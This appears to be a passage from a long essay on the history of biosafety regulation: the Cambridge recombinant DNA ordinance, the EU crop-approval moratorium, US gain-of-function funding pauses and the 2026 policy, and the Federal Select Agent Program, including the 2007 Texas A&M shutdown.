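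The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) required every recombinant DNA experiment in the city to follow the NIH guidelines, whoever paid for it. It assigned a new city committee to review proposals and visit laboratories, and it banned experiments that needed more containment than P3 with an EK2 host. Violators faced a fine of $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close their laboratories, which would have troubled Harvard far more than the fine.

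If NIH lowered the containment level that the 1976 guidelines required for an experiment, the change did not apply in Cambridge until the city's committee had reviewed and approved it.

MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom* (2025) describes research by the historian Robin Scheffler, who argues that Cambridge's rules helped the industry settle there. Banks and property developers were more willing to pay for laboratory buildings once they knew what the city would permit. When the city accidentally left the rules out of its published bylaws in the late 1970s, officials at Biogen, a young company, reminded it to put them back. In 1981 the city extended the rules to manufacturing. The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA* named private firms as the main target, among them Biogen, which was planning to open in East Cambridge. Biogen's officials had already said they would be happy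 to follow the NIH guidelines.

It is hard to say how much the ordinance contributed, because the firms also wanted to be near the universities, where some of their founders taught. Some Californian companies looked for places without rules. In nearby Somerville, Genetics Institute withdrew its plan for a laboratory in 1981 after failing to win over a local alderman, who told The Harvard Crimson, in *DNA Firm Withdraws Bid Amid Regulation*, that he would prefer to ban all DNA research. Companies seem to have tolerated strict rules fairly well when they knew in advance how to comply.

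### Relaxation and the 2026 draft

NIH had left itself free to amend the guidelines, and it soon began loosening them. Fredrickson, the NIH director at the time, wrote a memoir of the dispute. Its chapter on revising the guidelines covers 1976 to 1978, and the one called "Winding Down" covers 1979 to 1981. By then scientists had found that bacteria exchange genes in nature anyway, and most had concluded that an accidental disaster was very unlikely. The first cloned genes had also drawn attention to the benefits of the research. Because the rules were conditions on grants, NIH could relax them without asking Congress to repeal a law.

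The guidelines nevertheless lasted half a century. NIH now proposes to replace them with a policy on all biological hazards to human health. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), published on 19 August, covers natural pathogens, toxins and prions (misfolded proteins that cause brain disease) as well as genetically modified cells and organisms. It drops the current guidelines' coverage of genetically modified plants and of any deliberate release outside containment, such as a field trial.

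The draft would require two kinds of approval. An institution could not start any covered research until NIH had accepted its written assurance of compliance, which would be valid for up to four years. NIH would also have to approve certain projects in advance, such as work on a new agent with no assigned risk group. A committee at the institution would review most other work, and it could delegate low-risk projects to one or a few of its members. Institutions would have to report serious incidents to NIH within 24 hours and publish their incident reports.

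The means of enforcement has barely changed since 1976. The policy would remain a term of NIH awards (NIH, 2026). An institution that takes any NIH money would have to apply the policy to all its biomedical research on these hazards, including privately funded projects. A company with no NIH money could ignore it, and the same gap has weakened later pauses on pathogen research. NIH asked the public how it might encourage such organisations to comply voluntarily, and comments closed on 19 October 2026.

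A replacement would probably have more force in Cambridge. The city's current code (City of Cambridge, *Recombinant DNA Technology*, 2022) adopts the federal guidelines together with any later "amendments, revisions or substitutions". A private firm there may therefore be legally bound to apply the new policy to its recombinant DNA work, although NIH could not compel it to.

### Europe stops approving crops

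European law regulates genetic engineering by stage. Two directives, laws that member states must write into their own legislation, date from 1990. One covers the contained use of genetically modified microorganisms, or work behind barriers that keep them away from people and the environment. Laboratories notify a national authority, and the riskier classes of work need its consent. The other covers deliberate release. A national authority can permit a field trial, but a product needs EU-wide approval before anyone may sell it. The EU replaced the release directive with a stricter version in 2001.

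The halt applied only at the last of these approval points. A company that wanted to sell a modified crop applied to one country, which assessed the application and passed the file to the others. If any of them objected, the governments voted on it. Approvals stopped after October 1998. In June 1999 five governments, led by France and Denmark, declared that they would block new approvals until the EU had rules on labelling and tracing modified products. The EU passed no law imposing a moratorium and did not need one, because selling an unapproved crop was already illegal.

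Laboratories could continue their research throughout the halt on approvals. A plant scientist in Ghent or Norwich could still insert a gene, study the result and apply for a field trial.

The United States, Canada and Argentina, which grew modified crops for export, complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO). In its complaint of May 2003, the United States challenged both the halt on approvals and the bans that some member states kept on products the EU had already approved, according to InforMEA, a United Nations portal on environmental law. The EU denied that any moratorium existed. But the WTO panel found a general de facto moratorium between June 1999 and August 2003, when the WTO established the panel, according to a WTO summary (2006).

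In its ruling of 29 September 2006, the panel objected to the undue delay in handling applications. It did not decide whether modified crops were safe, or whether Europe could require approval before sale. The halt had already ended by then. The new labelling and tracing rules took effect in April 2004, and the following month the European Commission approved an insect-resistant sweetcorn for food.

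Europe has only recently begun to loosen the law itself. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice held that organisms made with newer gene-editing methods fell under the existing rules on genetically modified organisms. The European Commission proposed lighter rules for some edited plants in 2023, and the EU adopted them on 17 June 2026. The regulation entered into force on 16 July, but the old rules govern these plants until it applies on 17 July 2028.

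The new law covers targeted mutagenesis, which changes a plant's own DNA at a chosen place, and cisgenesis, which adds genes from plants that could breed with it. The law treats category 1 plants as equivalent to conventionally bred ones, and authorities will have to verify that a plant belongs in that category. Category 2 plants stay under the existing rules for modified organisms, according to the European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026). The European Commission's *New genomic techniques* explains that plants with genes from unrelated species, and all modified animals and microorganisms, also stay under those rules. The law will first apply five years after it was proposed, whereas NIH began revising its guidelines almost as soon as it had issued them.

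### The two halts compared

| | Experiments, 1974–75 | Crop approvals, 1998–2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Just over seven months for most of the deferred work | About five and a half years |
| Legal basis | None | An existing ban on sale without approval |
| Whom it stopped | Scientists planning two types of experiment | Companies seeking to sell a new modified crop in the EU |
| Main cost | Postponed experiments | Lost sales and a long trade dispute |
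| Laboratory work | Partly stopped | Lawful throughout |
| What ended it | Agreement on containment | New rules on labelling and tracing |

The European halt faced a much harder test than Berg's. It survived years of pressure from large companies and three exporting governments because officials only had to withhold approval. Berg's halt needed the continuing consent of everyone who could break it, but only for a short time. Its perfect record is therefore weak evidence of how scientists would have behaved in the third year of a pause, with a valuable product in sight. The race for the insulin gene, which began soon afterwards, suggests that some of them would have found it difficult to comply.

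Neither halt would have served the other's purpose, because Berg's committee feared an infection that began in a laboratory, while the European governments were worried about genetically modified crops in fields and food.

The effect of the European halt on research is uncertain. The law did not restrict laboratories, but the closed market may still have discouraged companies from developing new crops. UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body, reports an American claim that the halt had helped persuade some developing countries to impede their own research. Europe replied that governments had a right to assess the risks carefully before approving anything. These were arguments in a lawsuit, not measurements of how much research was lost. The direct effect of the 1974 halt on research was easier to see and probably small, since, according to the National Library of Medicine's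 history, the pause slowed progress only briefly.

### Two readings of Asilomar

Admirers treat Asilomar as a model of restraint because scientists noticed a possible danger before anyone had been hurt, stopped the work that worried them most, and resumed it under rules they could revise as they learned more. Cook-Deegan criticizes how NIH handled violations but still calls the guidelines a remarkable success, because they adapted to new knowledge and most scientists respected them.

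Critics see a narrow agreement among specialists who wanted to keep control of their own field. The participants discussed accidental biohazards and left most of the wider questions for later. They warned in their statement that large-scale use in industry, medicine and agriculture might bring serious problems, but proposed no way of governing it. Scheffler points out that they had not considered public health in a crowded city, the issue that alarmed people in Cambridge. *Current Opinion*, by the radical scientists' group Science for the People, called for a much wider moratorium that would also cover industrial work and research on biological weapons.

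Good evidence suggests that the guidelines helped prevent legislation. Congress had two bills by March 1977 and fourteen more over the next few years, and people in Washington assumed that one would pass. Fredrickson worked to keep the review of experiments flexible and mostly in the hands of research institutions, scientists lobbied hard against a statute, and no bill passed. But the growing belief that the experiments were safe also weakened the case for a law, and Asilomar was only partly responsible for that.

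Luck also played a part. The San Francisco group discovered its violation in the month when debate in Washington was most heated, but the story did not come out until the autumn. Cook-Deegan thinks that earlier news might have led Congress to impose a stricter and more centralised system. In hindsight, such a law would have burdened a useful and mostly harmless field. But if the hazard had been real, the country would have been relying on private laboratories to follow rules that nobody could enforce outside a few towns.

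## Gain-of-function research and the limits of control through funding

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or enhanced properties. Much of it is uncontroversial, such as engineering bacteria to make human insulin. The dispute is over experiments that make a pathogen deadlier, easier to catch or harder to treat. Supporters hope to learn which mutations to watch for in nature and to begin developing vaccines earlier. Critics fear that an altered pathogen will infect a laboratory worker and spread.

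This hazard is more concrete than the one Berg's committee imagined in 1974, because the researchers often start with organisms that already make people ill. The US government has still relied on conditions on its funding, as it did with the NIH Guidelines for recombinant DNA. Since 2012 it has issued five general policies of this kind, and it has twice stopped funding some of the work.

### Two bird flu papers and a voluntary pause

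In 2011 two laboratories made versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in flu research. Ron Fouchier led one at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. H5N1 had killed more than half of the nearly 600 people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from one person to another. NIH had helped pay for both projects. The public argument began only when the finished papers reached the journals *Science* and *Nature*.

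In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government on research that others could misuse, recommended that the journals leave out the details, but it could not require them to. On 20 January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced that they would stop such experiments for 60 days to allow time for discussion. The board reversed its advice in March after seeing revised versions of the two papers, and the journals had published both in full by the end of June. The Dutch government had made Fouchier apply for an export licence before sending his manuscript abroad, which he did under protest.

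The pause was meant to last 60 days but lasted a year. In January 2013 the researchers ended it for laboratories in countries that had settled the conditions for the work. US-funded laboratories were to wait for US rules, and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published its criteria for funding H5N1 experiments the following month.

Unlike Berg's group, which had stopped before anyone did the experiments that worried them most, the flu researchers stopped after their experiments had succeeded. Their pause could delay further work but not prevent the result that had caused the alarm.

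The government had also begun writing general rules. A policy of March 2012 required funding agencies to look for "dual use research of concern", research whose results someone could readily use to do harm, among projects on 15 listed pathogens and toxins. A second policy, published in the Federal Register (2014), gave duties to the institutions doing the research and required them to certify compliance when they sought funding.

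### The funding pause of 2014

Several accidents in the summer of 2014 undermined the argument that good laboratories could be trusted. Dozens of staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have been exposed to live anthrax, one of the agency's laboratories had shipped flu samples contaminated with H5N1, and a worker found forgotten vials of smallpox virus in a storeroom on the NIH campus.

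On 17 October 2014 the White House paused new federal funding for certain experiments on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, two severe lung diseases. The pause covered work that researchers could reasonably expect to make these viruses more dangerous in mammals, or more transmissible among them through the air. The White House also asked everyone already doing such work to stop voluntarily, whether or not the government funded it. A scientist who would soon need another grant from the National Institutes of Health had little choice, but a privately funded one could refuse without any obvious consequence.

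NIH identified 21 projects that the pause affected. Some of the researchers objected that their work was clearly protective. Testing a treatment for MERS, for example, requires an animal that gets sick from the virus, and developing one can count as making the virus more dangerous in mammals. NIH eventually exempted ten of the 21 projects, which suggests that the definition covered a good deal of work that officials did not want to stop once they had looked at it.

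The other eleven waited until 19 December 2017, when NIH lifted the pause after a little more than three years. It did so because HHS now had the review process the government had promised, although nobody had found the experiments to be any safer.

### Three reviews in five years

The 2017 framework covered pathogens that had been made more transmissible or more virulent and were likely to spread uncontrollably among people and cause serious illness. If an HHS agency wanted to fund a project that it reasonably anticipated would create, transfer or use such a pathogen, it had to send the proposal to a department-level committee. The framework did not cover routine surveillance or vaccine production.

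By early 2023 the committee had reviewed three projects. Few scientists may have wanted to do such experiments, the framework may have deterred them, or NIH may have referred too few proposals. The committee saw only the proposals NIH chose to refer, so the number of reviews doesn't show why there were so few. In January 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that HHS had not defined "reasonably anticipated" clearly enough.

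The best-known dispute over those words concerns a decision NIH made during the pause. An NIH grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit, supported research on bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. In 2016 NIH concluded that the hybrid viruses planned under the grant fell outside the pause. As a safeguard, it required EcoHealth to stop and report immediately if any hybrid grew more than ten times as well as its parent strain.

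Some of the hybrids later made laboratory mice sicker. NIH told Congress in 2021 that EcoHealth had failed to report this promptly, and EcoHealth replied that it had reported the result in a 2018 progress report. Peter Daszak, who ran EcoHealth, and Anthony Fauci, who headed the NIH institute that funded it, testified that the experiments did not meet the definition used for the pause. U.S. Right to Know, a campaign group that has long criticised the research, reports in *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* that some scientists and politicians called this testimony false.

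NIH has said that the viruses in these experiments were too distantly related to the COVID virus to have become it. The argument over how to classify the project does not depend on how the pandemic began, because officials had classified it by the results they expected and critics by the results it produced.

### An executive order and forty suspended projects

In May 2024 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) issued a single policy to replace those of 2012, 2014 and 2017. It divided the research into two categories, broadly dual-use work and work on pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. Under NIH's plan for applying it, researchers would flag possible cases and a committee at their institution would decide which category, if any, they belonged in. Institutions had a year to prepare for the start date of 6 May 2025.

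On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292. According to *Dangerous Gain of Function (dGOF)*, a University of Minnesota guidance page for its researchers, the order paused research that could make a natural pathogen or toxin more dangerous to Americans and called for a new policy within 120 days. On 7 May, one day after the 2024 rules were due to begin, NIH's *Implementation Update* withdrew the agency's plan for them and stopped new applications for "dangerous gain-of-function research".

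In June NIH ended its support for projects it was already funding that met the order's definition if foreign organisations were carrying them out in "countries of concern", a group that includes China, or in countries with inadequate oversight. It suspended all the other projects that met the definition. The NIH notice covered even collaborations that received no NIH money. The agency also required grant holders to review their ongoing work for such projects, as the University of Maine told its staff.

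According to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu, about 40 projects stopped, roughly half of them on tuberculosis and some on antibodies. The 2014 pause had named three kinds of virus and did not include tuberculosis, which is a bacterial disease.

The new policy was due on 2 September 2025, but it is dated 20 July 2026 and was released on 28 July. The suspensions were to last at least until the policy took effect, so they continued through more than ten months of delay without anyone having to decide to extend them. The scientists in 1974 had set a date for their own meeting, whereas the researchers whose work was suspended in 2025 had to wait for officials to finish the policy and could not speed it up.

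### What the 2026 policy prohibits

The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research outright. Earlier policies had mostly required extra review. The ban applies to work with any biological agent that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" at least one of seven outcomes:

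1. making the agent's effects more harmful
2. disrupting a useful immune response to it, or making a vaccine against it less effective
3. giving it resistance to useful drugs or other treatments, or helping it evade detection
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disseminate
5. changing which hosts or tissues it can infect
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
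7. creating or recreating an eradicated or extinct agent

The project must also be one that could have "significant negative societal consequences". The policy defines these broadly enough to include a surge of patients that overwhelms hospitals, the loss of trade in a farm product, and the spread of hazardous information.

A separate ban covers all federally funded life sciences research, however harmless, in countries of concern, or by listed institutions or people elsewhere outside the United States. In other countries, an agency must check that the local institution can provide adequate oversight before funding research that could pose a threat.

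"Potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, which could possibly lead to one of the seven outcomes, falls between the banned work and ordinary biology. The government may still fund it, but only after a review. Before applying, the lead scientist and an institutional committee of at least five experts prepare an initial analysis of risks and benefits. If the agency is seriously considering the proposal, the scientist and committee write a full assessment and a plan to reduce the risk, including any changes to the experiment. A single review body for the whole government then aims to make a recommendation within 90 days, or within 30 in an emergency or for reasons of national security.

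The funding agencies set up this body, its members include government officials, and the agency concerned makes the final decision, though the text calls the body an "independent third-party" reviewer. It is more independent than the arrangement it replaces, in which HHS reviewed research that its own agencies wanted to fund. Its members must have no conflicts of interest, and it must publish an annual report on its recommendations.

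### Attestations, audits and the duty to stop

The government learns about these experiments mainly from the people who want to do them. Every lead scientist who applies for federal life sciences funding must state in writing whether the project meets either definition. An official at the institution certifies "under penalty of law" that the application is accurate. The agency then checks the answers of applicants it may fund.

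A scientist who wanted to avoid review would answer no. The policy therefore allows the review body to audit a random sample of up to 25% of these negative attestations each year, but it sets no minimum. An audit of the paperwork can show only whether someone classified a plan correctly, and the policy creates no corps of inspectors to check whether the laboratory work matches the plan.

Scientists must keep assessing the work after it begins. If a project may have crossed into the banned category, the lead scientist must halt it immediately and notify the institution and the funding agency within 24 hours. If it seems to have become a "potential" case, the scientist should halt and report it, but the policy doesn't specify within how many hours.

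Violators may lose their current federal funding at once and become ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years. The policy allows the government to treat a scientist's violation as the employer's. It also makes compliance material to payment under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover up to three times its losses from people who defraud it. A whistleblower who brings a successful case under that law receives a share of the money recovered, so a false attestation could lead to a lawsuit even if no auditor read it.

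These penalties are much more severe than the loss of one grant. Five years without federal life sciences money could close whole departments at a large medical school, so its administrators have good reason to watch their scientists closely. They also have reason to be overcautious, because under the policy an institution can face the same penalties for failing to recognise an unexpected result as for failing to report it.

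### Unclear deadlines

The policy is inconsistent about when all this must begin. Its opening section gives agencies 180 days to issue guidance, but its implementation section gives them 120. NIH's notice about the policy, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), uses 120 days. The policy counts the days from the date of issue, and the document is dated 20 July, but Cobb's summary for a federation of American scientific societies, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (2026), counts them from the release on 28 July.

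| Task | Time allowed | Due, counting from 20 July | Due, counting from 28 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set up the government-wide review body | 90 days | 18 October 2026 | 26 October 2026 |
| Issue agency guidance, under the implementation section | 120 days | 17 November 2026 | 25 November 2026 |
| Issue agency guidance, under the opening section | 180 days | 16 January 2027 | 24 January 2027 |
| Set up committees and name contacts at institutions | 180 days | 16 January 2027 | 24 January 2027 |

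The first two dates had passed by December 2026 on either count, but it is unclear whether the agencies met them. NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*, a web page the agency updated after 19 August, still listed the flagged projects as paused.

The 40 or so suspended projects will stay suspended until both the guidance and the review body exist. Even then they will not restart automatically, because NIH will process them under the new policy, which means another review for "potential" cases. If the reviewers had begun on 17 November and taken their full 90 days, the first answers would have come in mid-February 2027, about 20 months after the suspensions began.

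### Classifying an experiment by its result

It is harder to check whether gain-of-function policy covers an experiment than whether a study is a drug trial or a virus is on a list, because the answer depends on the experiment's result, and nobody has done the experiment yet. Scientists often have less reason to do an experiment when they can confidently predict its result.

The 2026 policy deals with this by applying its test at different times. A project that "seeks" a banned outcome can be identified from its proposal. One that "achieves" the outcome can be identified only after the more dangerous organism exists, so the duty to halt can prevent only further work. Applying the test to any other project requires a forecast of its outcome.

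Whoever makes that forecast has to distinguish a "substantial risk" of a banned outcome, which rules out federal funding, from a mere potential for one, which leads to review. Under the policy, an outcome is a potential one if experts would expect it with "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely. The policy puts no number on either threshold, so two honest committees could disagree about whether the government may fund the same proposal.

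Whether an experiment counts as gain-of-function research can depend on which virus the result is compared with, and the right comparison is not always obvious. In October 2022, researchers at Boston University reported that they had made a hybrid of the original strain of the COVID virus and the Omicron variant. The hybrid killed 80% of the mice infected with it, while the original strain killed 100% and Omicron killed none. The university said that the hybrid was less dangerous than the original strain and denied that the work was gain-of-function research. NIH officials said that the scientists should have told them about the work in advance. The university replied that it had no duty to do so, partly because it had paid for the experiments itself.

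A list of pathogens avoids much of this argument. The 2012 policy used one, and a biologist could quickly tell whether it covered a project. But a list does not cover a dangerous organism made from an unlisted one, and it can burden routine work on the organisms it names. The new policy replaces the list with a judgement about risk. Butler Snow's *New federal policy prohibits certain gain of function research*, a law firm's advice to its clients, warns that the requirements could now reach research on any biological agent. Researchers would find it harder to evade the rule by choosing a different organism, but also harder to know whether it covers them.

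Some of the banned work is easier to identify. If someone plans to recreate an extinct virus or build a mirror organism, the virus or organism is named in the plan. The policy bans mirror organisms in a footnote to the first outcome. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but life uses almost entirely one form of each. A mirror organism would be a microbe built from the opposite forms. Scientists fear that immune systems might not recognise it and natural predators might not be able to digest it, so it could spread with little to stop it.

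Nobody has made a mirror organism, so the funding ban has come before the capability, which is unusual in this history. The ban also disrupts little research, because few existing projects depend on the work. Huxiu (虎嗅网) reported that no government had yet banned the research by law, and that scientists disagree about whether a ban is premature.

### Objections and replies

Even some supporters of tighter regulation dislike the new wording. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has argued for stricter controls for years, says the policy could turn out anywhere "from too permissive to too restrictive", in an article summarised in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). Much will depend on the agencies' guidance and on who sits on the review body.

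Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosafety specialist at Johns Hopkins University, is more critical. She thinks the policy is meant to discourage all kinds of research on infectious disease. Its intent is hard to know, but it could plausibly have that effect. A scientist choosing between two projects will tend to prefer the one that doesn't need a risk assessment, a mitigation plan and a 90-day review, and that can't cause the university to lose its funding if the results are unexpected. The effect will be hard to measure because nobody can count the proposals that scientists never write.

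The suspended tuberculosis projects are the critics' best evidence. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can usually treat it, so a laboratory accident is unlikely to start a pandemic. The disease also kills more than a million people a year, and research on how the bacterium resists drugs is directly relevant to saving them. Such research can easily come close to the third outcome on the government's list. A tuberculosis project might still pass under the 2026 policy, but the scientists first have to persuade the reviewers that its societal consequences would not be significant enough.

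Microbiologists also object to the ban itself. The American Society for Microbiology said the government should invest in safe facilities and training rather than risk banning useful work, according to *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, a report from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota. In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), experts warned that the limits could leave the country less prepared for an outbreak.

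Those who want strict rules reply by pointing to the size of the possible harm. In 2014 Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby of Johns Hopkins estimated that each year of work on a virulent, transmissible flu virus in one laboratory had a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic. Because a flu pandemic could kill many millions of people, even those small chances meant, on average, between 2,000 and 1.4 million deaths per laboratory per year. They argued that few experiments could justify such a risk, especially when scientists can study many of the same questions more safely.

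Fouchier answered that their figures came from accidents in other kinds of laboratory, and that the precautions in his own made the risk negligible. The two estimates differ enormously, mostly because of different assumptions about how often workers in the best laboratories become infected and whether they would pass the infection on. Such events are too rare to measure well. But both estimates concern pandemic flu and similar viruses, and neither gives much reason to suspend work on tuberculosis. The argument for strict control is strongest for a narrow group of pathogens, far fewer than the seven outcomes cover.

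The policy does not prohibit the development of essential medical products, and reviewers must weigh a project's contribution to them against the possible harm. This softens the ban and adds another judgement on which reviewers can differ.

### Work that the government does not pay for

The policy's main limitation is that it works only through federal funding. According to its first footnote, stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research by American organisations would need "additional statutory action". A working group of agencies is to explore what to do about private research. The CITI Program, which trains researchers in compliance, notes that the executive order also called for a strategy on work without federal funding.

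The policy partly controls privately funded research at institutions that take federal life sciences money. These institutions must check all their life sciences research against the definitions, including projects funded by foundations or companies, and report any dangerous or potentially dangerous work to their main federal funder every year. The report can stay confidential as business information. But the policy only "strongly" encourages institutions to develop procedures to stop privately funded work of this kind, so a university could apparently report such a project each year and continue it. NIH's draft biosafety policy would be stricter about private projects.

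An organisation with no federal money has no duties under the policy. The government encourages it to set up similar oversight and warns that failing to do so may count against it if it later applies for funding or a contract. This warning gives a company a reason to comply only if it wants federal money, as a young biotechnology firm hoping for a government vaccine contract does.

Purely computational research is exempt too, even when it uses software to design new forms of biological agent, unless it involves a listed foreign country, institution or person. The rules apply once a proposal includes plans to make the designed organism. The exemption keeps ordinary modelling free of paperwork, and a design alone cannot infect anyone. But the design could be the hardest part of the work, and someone outside the funding system could then make the organism without breaking the policy. OSTP is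 to convene a group to monitor developments that combine biology and artificial intelligence.

Congress has considered a stronger review body. The U.S. Senate's *Risky Research Review Act* (2024), which Senator Rand Paul introduced that July, would create a Life Sciences Research Security Board as an independent agency. With the Senate's consent, the President would appoint its nine members, including five scientists and two national security experts from outside government. Nobody could join within three years of working for the federal government, and the President could remove members only for reasons such as neglect of duty. The board would be much more independent of the funding agencies than the review body in the 2026 policy.

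The bill also differs from the policy in what it covers. It applies to research that could make a "potential pandemic pathogen" more transmissible or more virulent, and it names groups that count, including influenza viruses, the relatives of SARS and MERS, and the bacterium that causes plague. Ordinary seasonal flu is exempt unless someone has added genetic material from a pandemic pathogen. Tuberculosis is not named, though it might still meet the general test. The bill is broader than the policy in that its "high-risk" category includes collecting potential pandemic pathogens from nature and monitoring them.

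The board would be independent, but it would review only proposed federal funding. Under both the bill and the policy, a private laboratory that never applied for a federal grant could do the same experiments, unless they involved a pathogen that it is a crime to hold without registering.

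## Permits to possess dangerous pathogens

Since 2003 the Federal Select Agent Program has controlled who in the United States may possess, use or transfer the pathogens and toxins on a government list. Its rules apply to universities, companies and the government's own laboratories, regardless of who funds the work. Because its regulators control the material an experiment needs, they mostly do not have to predict what the experiment will produce.

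### The list and the register

Congress ordered the programme in laws it passed after the anthrax letters of 2001. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) regulates agents that threaten people, the Department of Agriculture regulates those that threaten animals or plants, and the two jointly regulate those that threaten both people and animals. The list includes the plague bacterium, the toxin ricin, foot-and-mouth virus and a bacterium that makes plants wilt. The agencies must review the list every two years. Justia's *Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service December 17, 2024* (2024) reproduces the notice of one revision.

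An organisation that wants to hold a listed agent must name the agent, the people who will handle it, the work they will do and the place where they will do it. Inspectors visit before the agencies issue a certificate, which the organisation must usually renew at least every three years. The certificate covers only the work it describes, so laboratories keep having to ask for permission. The Federal Select Agent Program gives these figures in its annual report for 2024:

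| What requires permission | What the authorities do | 2024 figures |
|---|---|---|
| Holding a listed agent | Review the application and inspect the site | 230 organisations registered at year end |
| An individual's access | Search electronic records, through the FBI | 8,902 people approved at year end; 18 barred during the year |
| A new agent, room or research aim | Review a change to the registration | 960 changes of all kinds approved |
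| A "restricted" experiment | Review the plan in advance | 2 requests, both approved |
| Moving an agent to another laboratory | Authorise the transfer | 231 transfers approved |

Companies made up 17% of the registered organisations, or 39 of them. Funding rules might never reach some of these.

The restricted experiments overlap with those covered by gain-of-function policy. They include making a listed agent resistant to a drug when that could make the disease harder to control, and making hybrids of the SARS and COVID viruses. Private laboratories need approval for these too, but the category is much narrower than the seven outcomes in the 2026 funding policy.

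Inspectors made 196 visits in 2024, and the rules allow them to arrive unannounced. The Federal Select Agent Program (2026) says it kept issuing inspection reports in 2025 despite a lapse in its funding, completing 164 that year after an average of 19 working days.

A laboratory that breaks the rules normally has 30 days to correct the violation, unless it agrees to a longer correction plan. The agencies can also revoke its registration or suspend all or part of it. In 2009 the maximum civil fines were $250,000 for an individual and $500,000 for an organisation, according to the Government Accountability Office's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009). Knowingly possessing a listed agent without registration is a federal crime that carries up to five years in prison. In 2024 the agencies did not suspend or revoke any registrations, but they referred 14 security matters to the FBI.

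Laboratories reported no thefts, nine losses and 273 releases that year. A release is any accident that exposes a worker or lets an agent past the main containment barriers. Record-keeping errors explained eight of the losses, and the laboratory recovered the material in the ninth. None of the releases made anyone ill. Unregistered laboratories, such as those that test patients' samples, reported 190 of the releases. Their staff often do not know that a sample contains a listed agent until they have handled it. The total is therefore a poor measure of the safety of registered research.

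### The halt at Texas A&M

In February 2006 a laboratory worker at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis, a disease that mainly affects livestock, while cleaning a chamber used for experiments with airborne *Brucella* bacteria. She was an experienced microbiologist but was not authorised to work with *Brucella*. CDC inspectors made a routine visit 13 days later and noticed nothing because, according to GAO, nobody yet knew of the infection and the university had not told CDC about the airborne experiments.

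A state laboratory confirmed the infection in April 2006. The university should have reported it immediately but waited a year, until the Sunshine Project, a small watchdog group in Austin, asked for its records under the Texas freedom of information law. Once CDC knew, it acted quickly. The American Veterinary Medical Association's *CDC shuts down some research at Texas A&M* (2007) reports that inspectors visited from 16 to 18 April 2007 and that CDC stopped the *Brucella* work on 20 April.

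In June the Sunshine Project revealed that three more workers had been exposed to the bacterium that causes Q fever. The university had not reported this either, because it believed it had to report only confirmed illnesses. On 30 June CDC stopped all the university's work with listed agents. A spokesman said the agency had never issued such a broad order, according to CIDRAP News' *CDC suspends work at Texas A&M biodefense lab* (2007).

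CDC sent 18 investigators in late July. Their findings, listed in CIDRAP News' *CDC details problems at Texas A&M biodefense lab* (2007), included:

- experiments that CDC had not approved
- at least seven instances of unapproved people having access to listed agents
- three missing vials
- incomplete records of who had entered the laboratories

CDC would not lift the halt until the university had dealt with every problem and investigators had returned to check. The Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research* adds that if the university had failed the review, it would have permanently lost its work with listed agents to other laboratories. University officials expected to restart by the end of 2007, but in late December, American School & University's *Texas A&M can't resume biodefense experiments* (2007) reported that CDC had refused to allow it and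 had not said when the halt would end.

In February 2008 Texas A&M agreed to pay $1 million, the largest fine in the programme's history. It had proposed paying $10,000 in September 2007. Most earlier fines had been between about $12,000 and $50,000, according to The Scientist's *$1 million fine for biosafety snafus*. Organisations that settle such cases deny liability, according to the HHS inspector general's record, *Select Agents and Toxins*.

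By then the full halt had lasted almost eight months, and the halt on *Brucella* work had lasted ten. CDC still had to reinspect the laboratories, and the university expected it to do so in early March.

The halt seems to have put more pressure on the university than the threat of a fine did. Its president, Elsa Murano, said she had offered the large sum so that work could resume sooner, according to CIDRAP News' *Texas A&M fined $1 million for lab safety lapses* (2008). The laboratory accounted for only about 1% of the university's research spending. The university may also have been avoiding a larger penalty, since the inspector general's office counted more than a dozen violations, at up to $500,000 each. Edward Hammond, a former director of the Sunshine Project, thought bad publicity was a stronger deterrent than either the halt or the fine.

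### Suspending a permit and suspending a grant

Texas A&M's biologists also work under the NIH Guidelines for recombinant DNA. According to the university's training slides, *CPRA Biohazards in Research* (2025), the guidelines bind every researcher at an institution with even one NIH project. If NIH suspends a grant, the laboratory loses the money but keeps its organisms, and another sponsor may be willing to pay. Under the 2007 order, by contrast, neither a private donation nor the $18 million that the Department of Homeland Security had given the university for biodefence research could make the work lawful.

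However, the order covered only one university, and other registered laboratories could continue the same research. The grant suspensions of 2025 stopped about 40 projects at once, many of them on tuberculosis, whose bacterium is not on the select agent list. The programme can suspend a laboratory's registration if the laboratory endangers health or safety by breaking the rules. That power is poorly suited to halting a whole field in which every laboratory is complying. The agencies would probably need new rules to do that.

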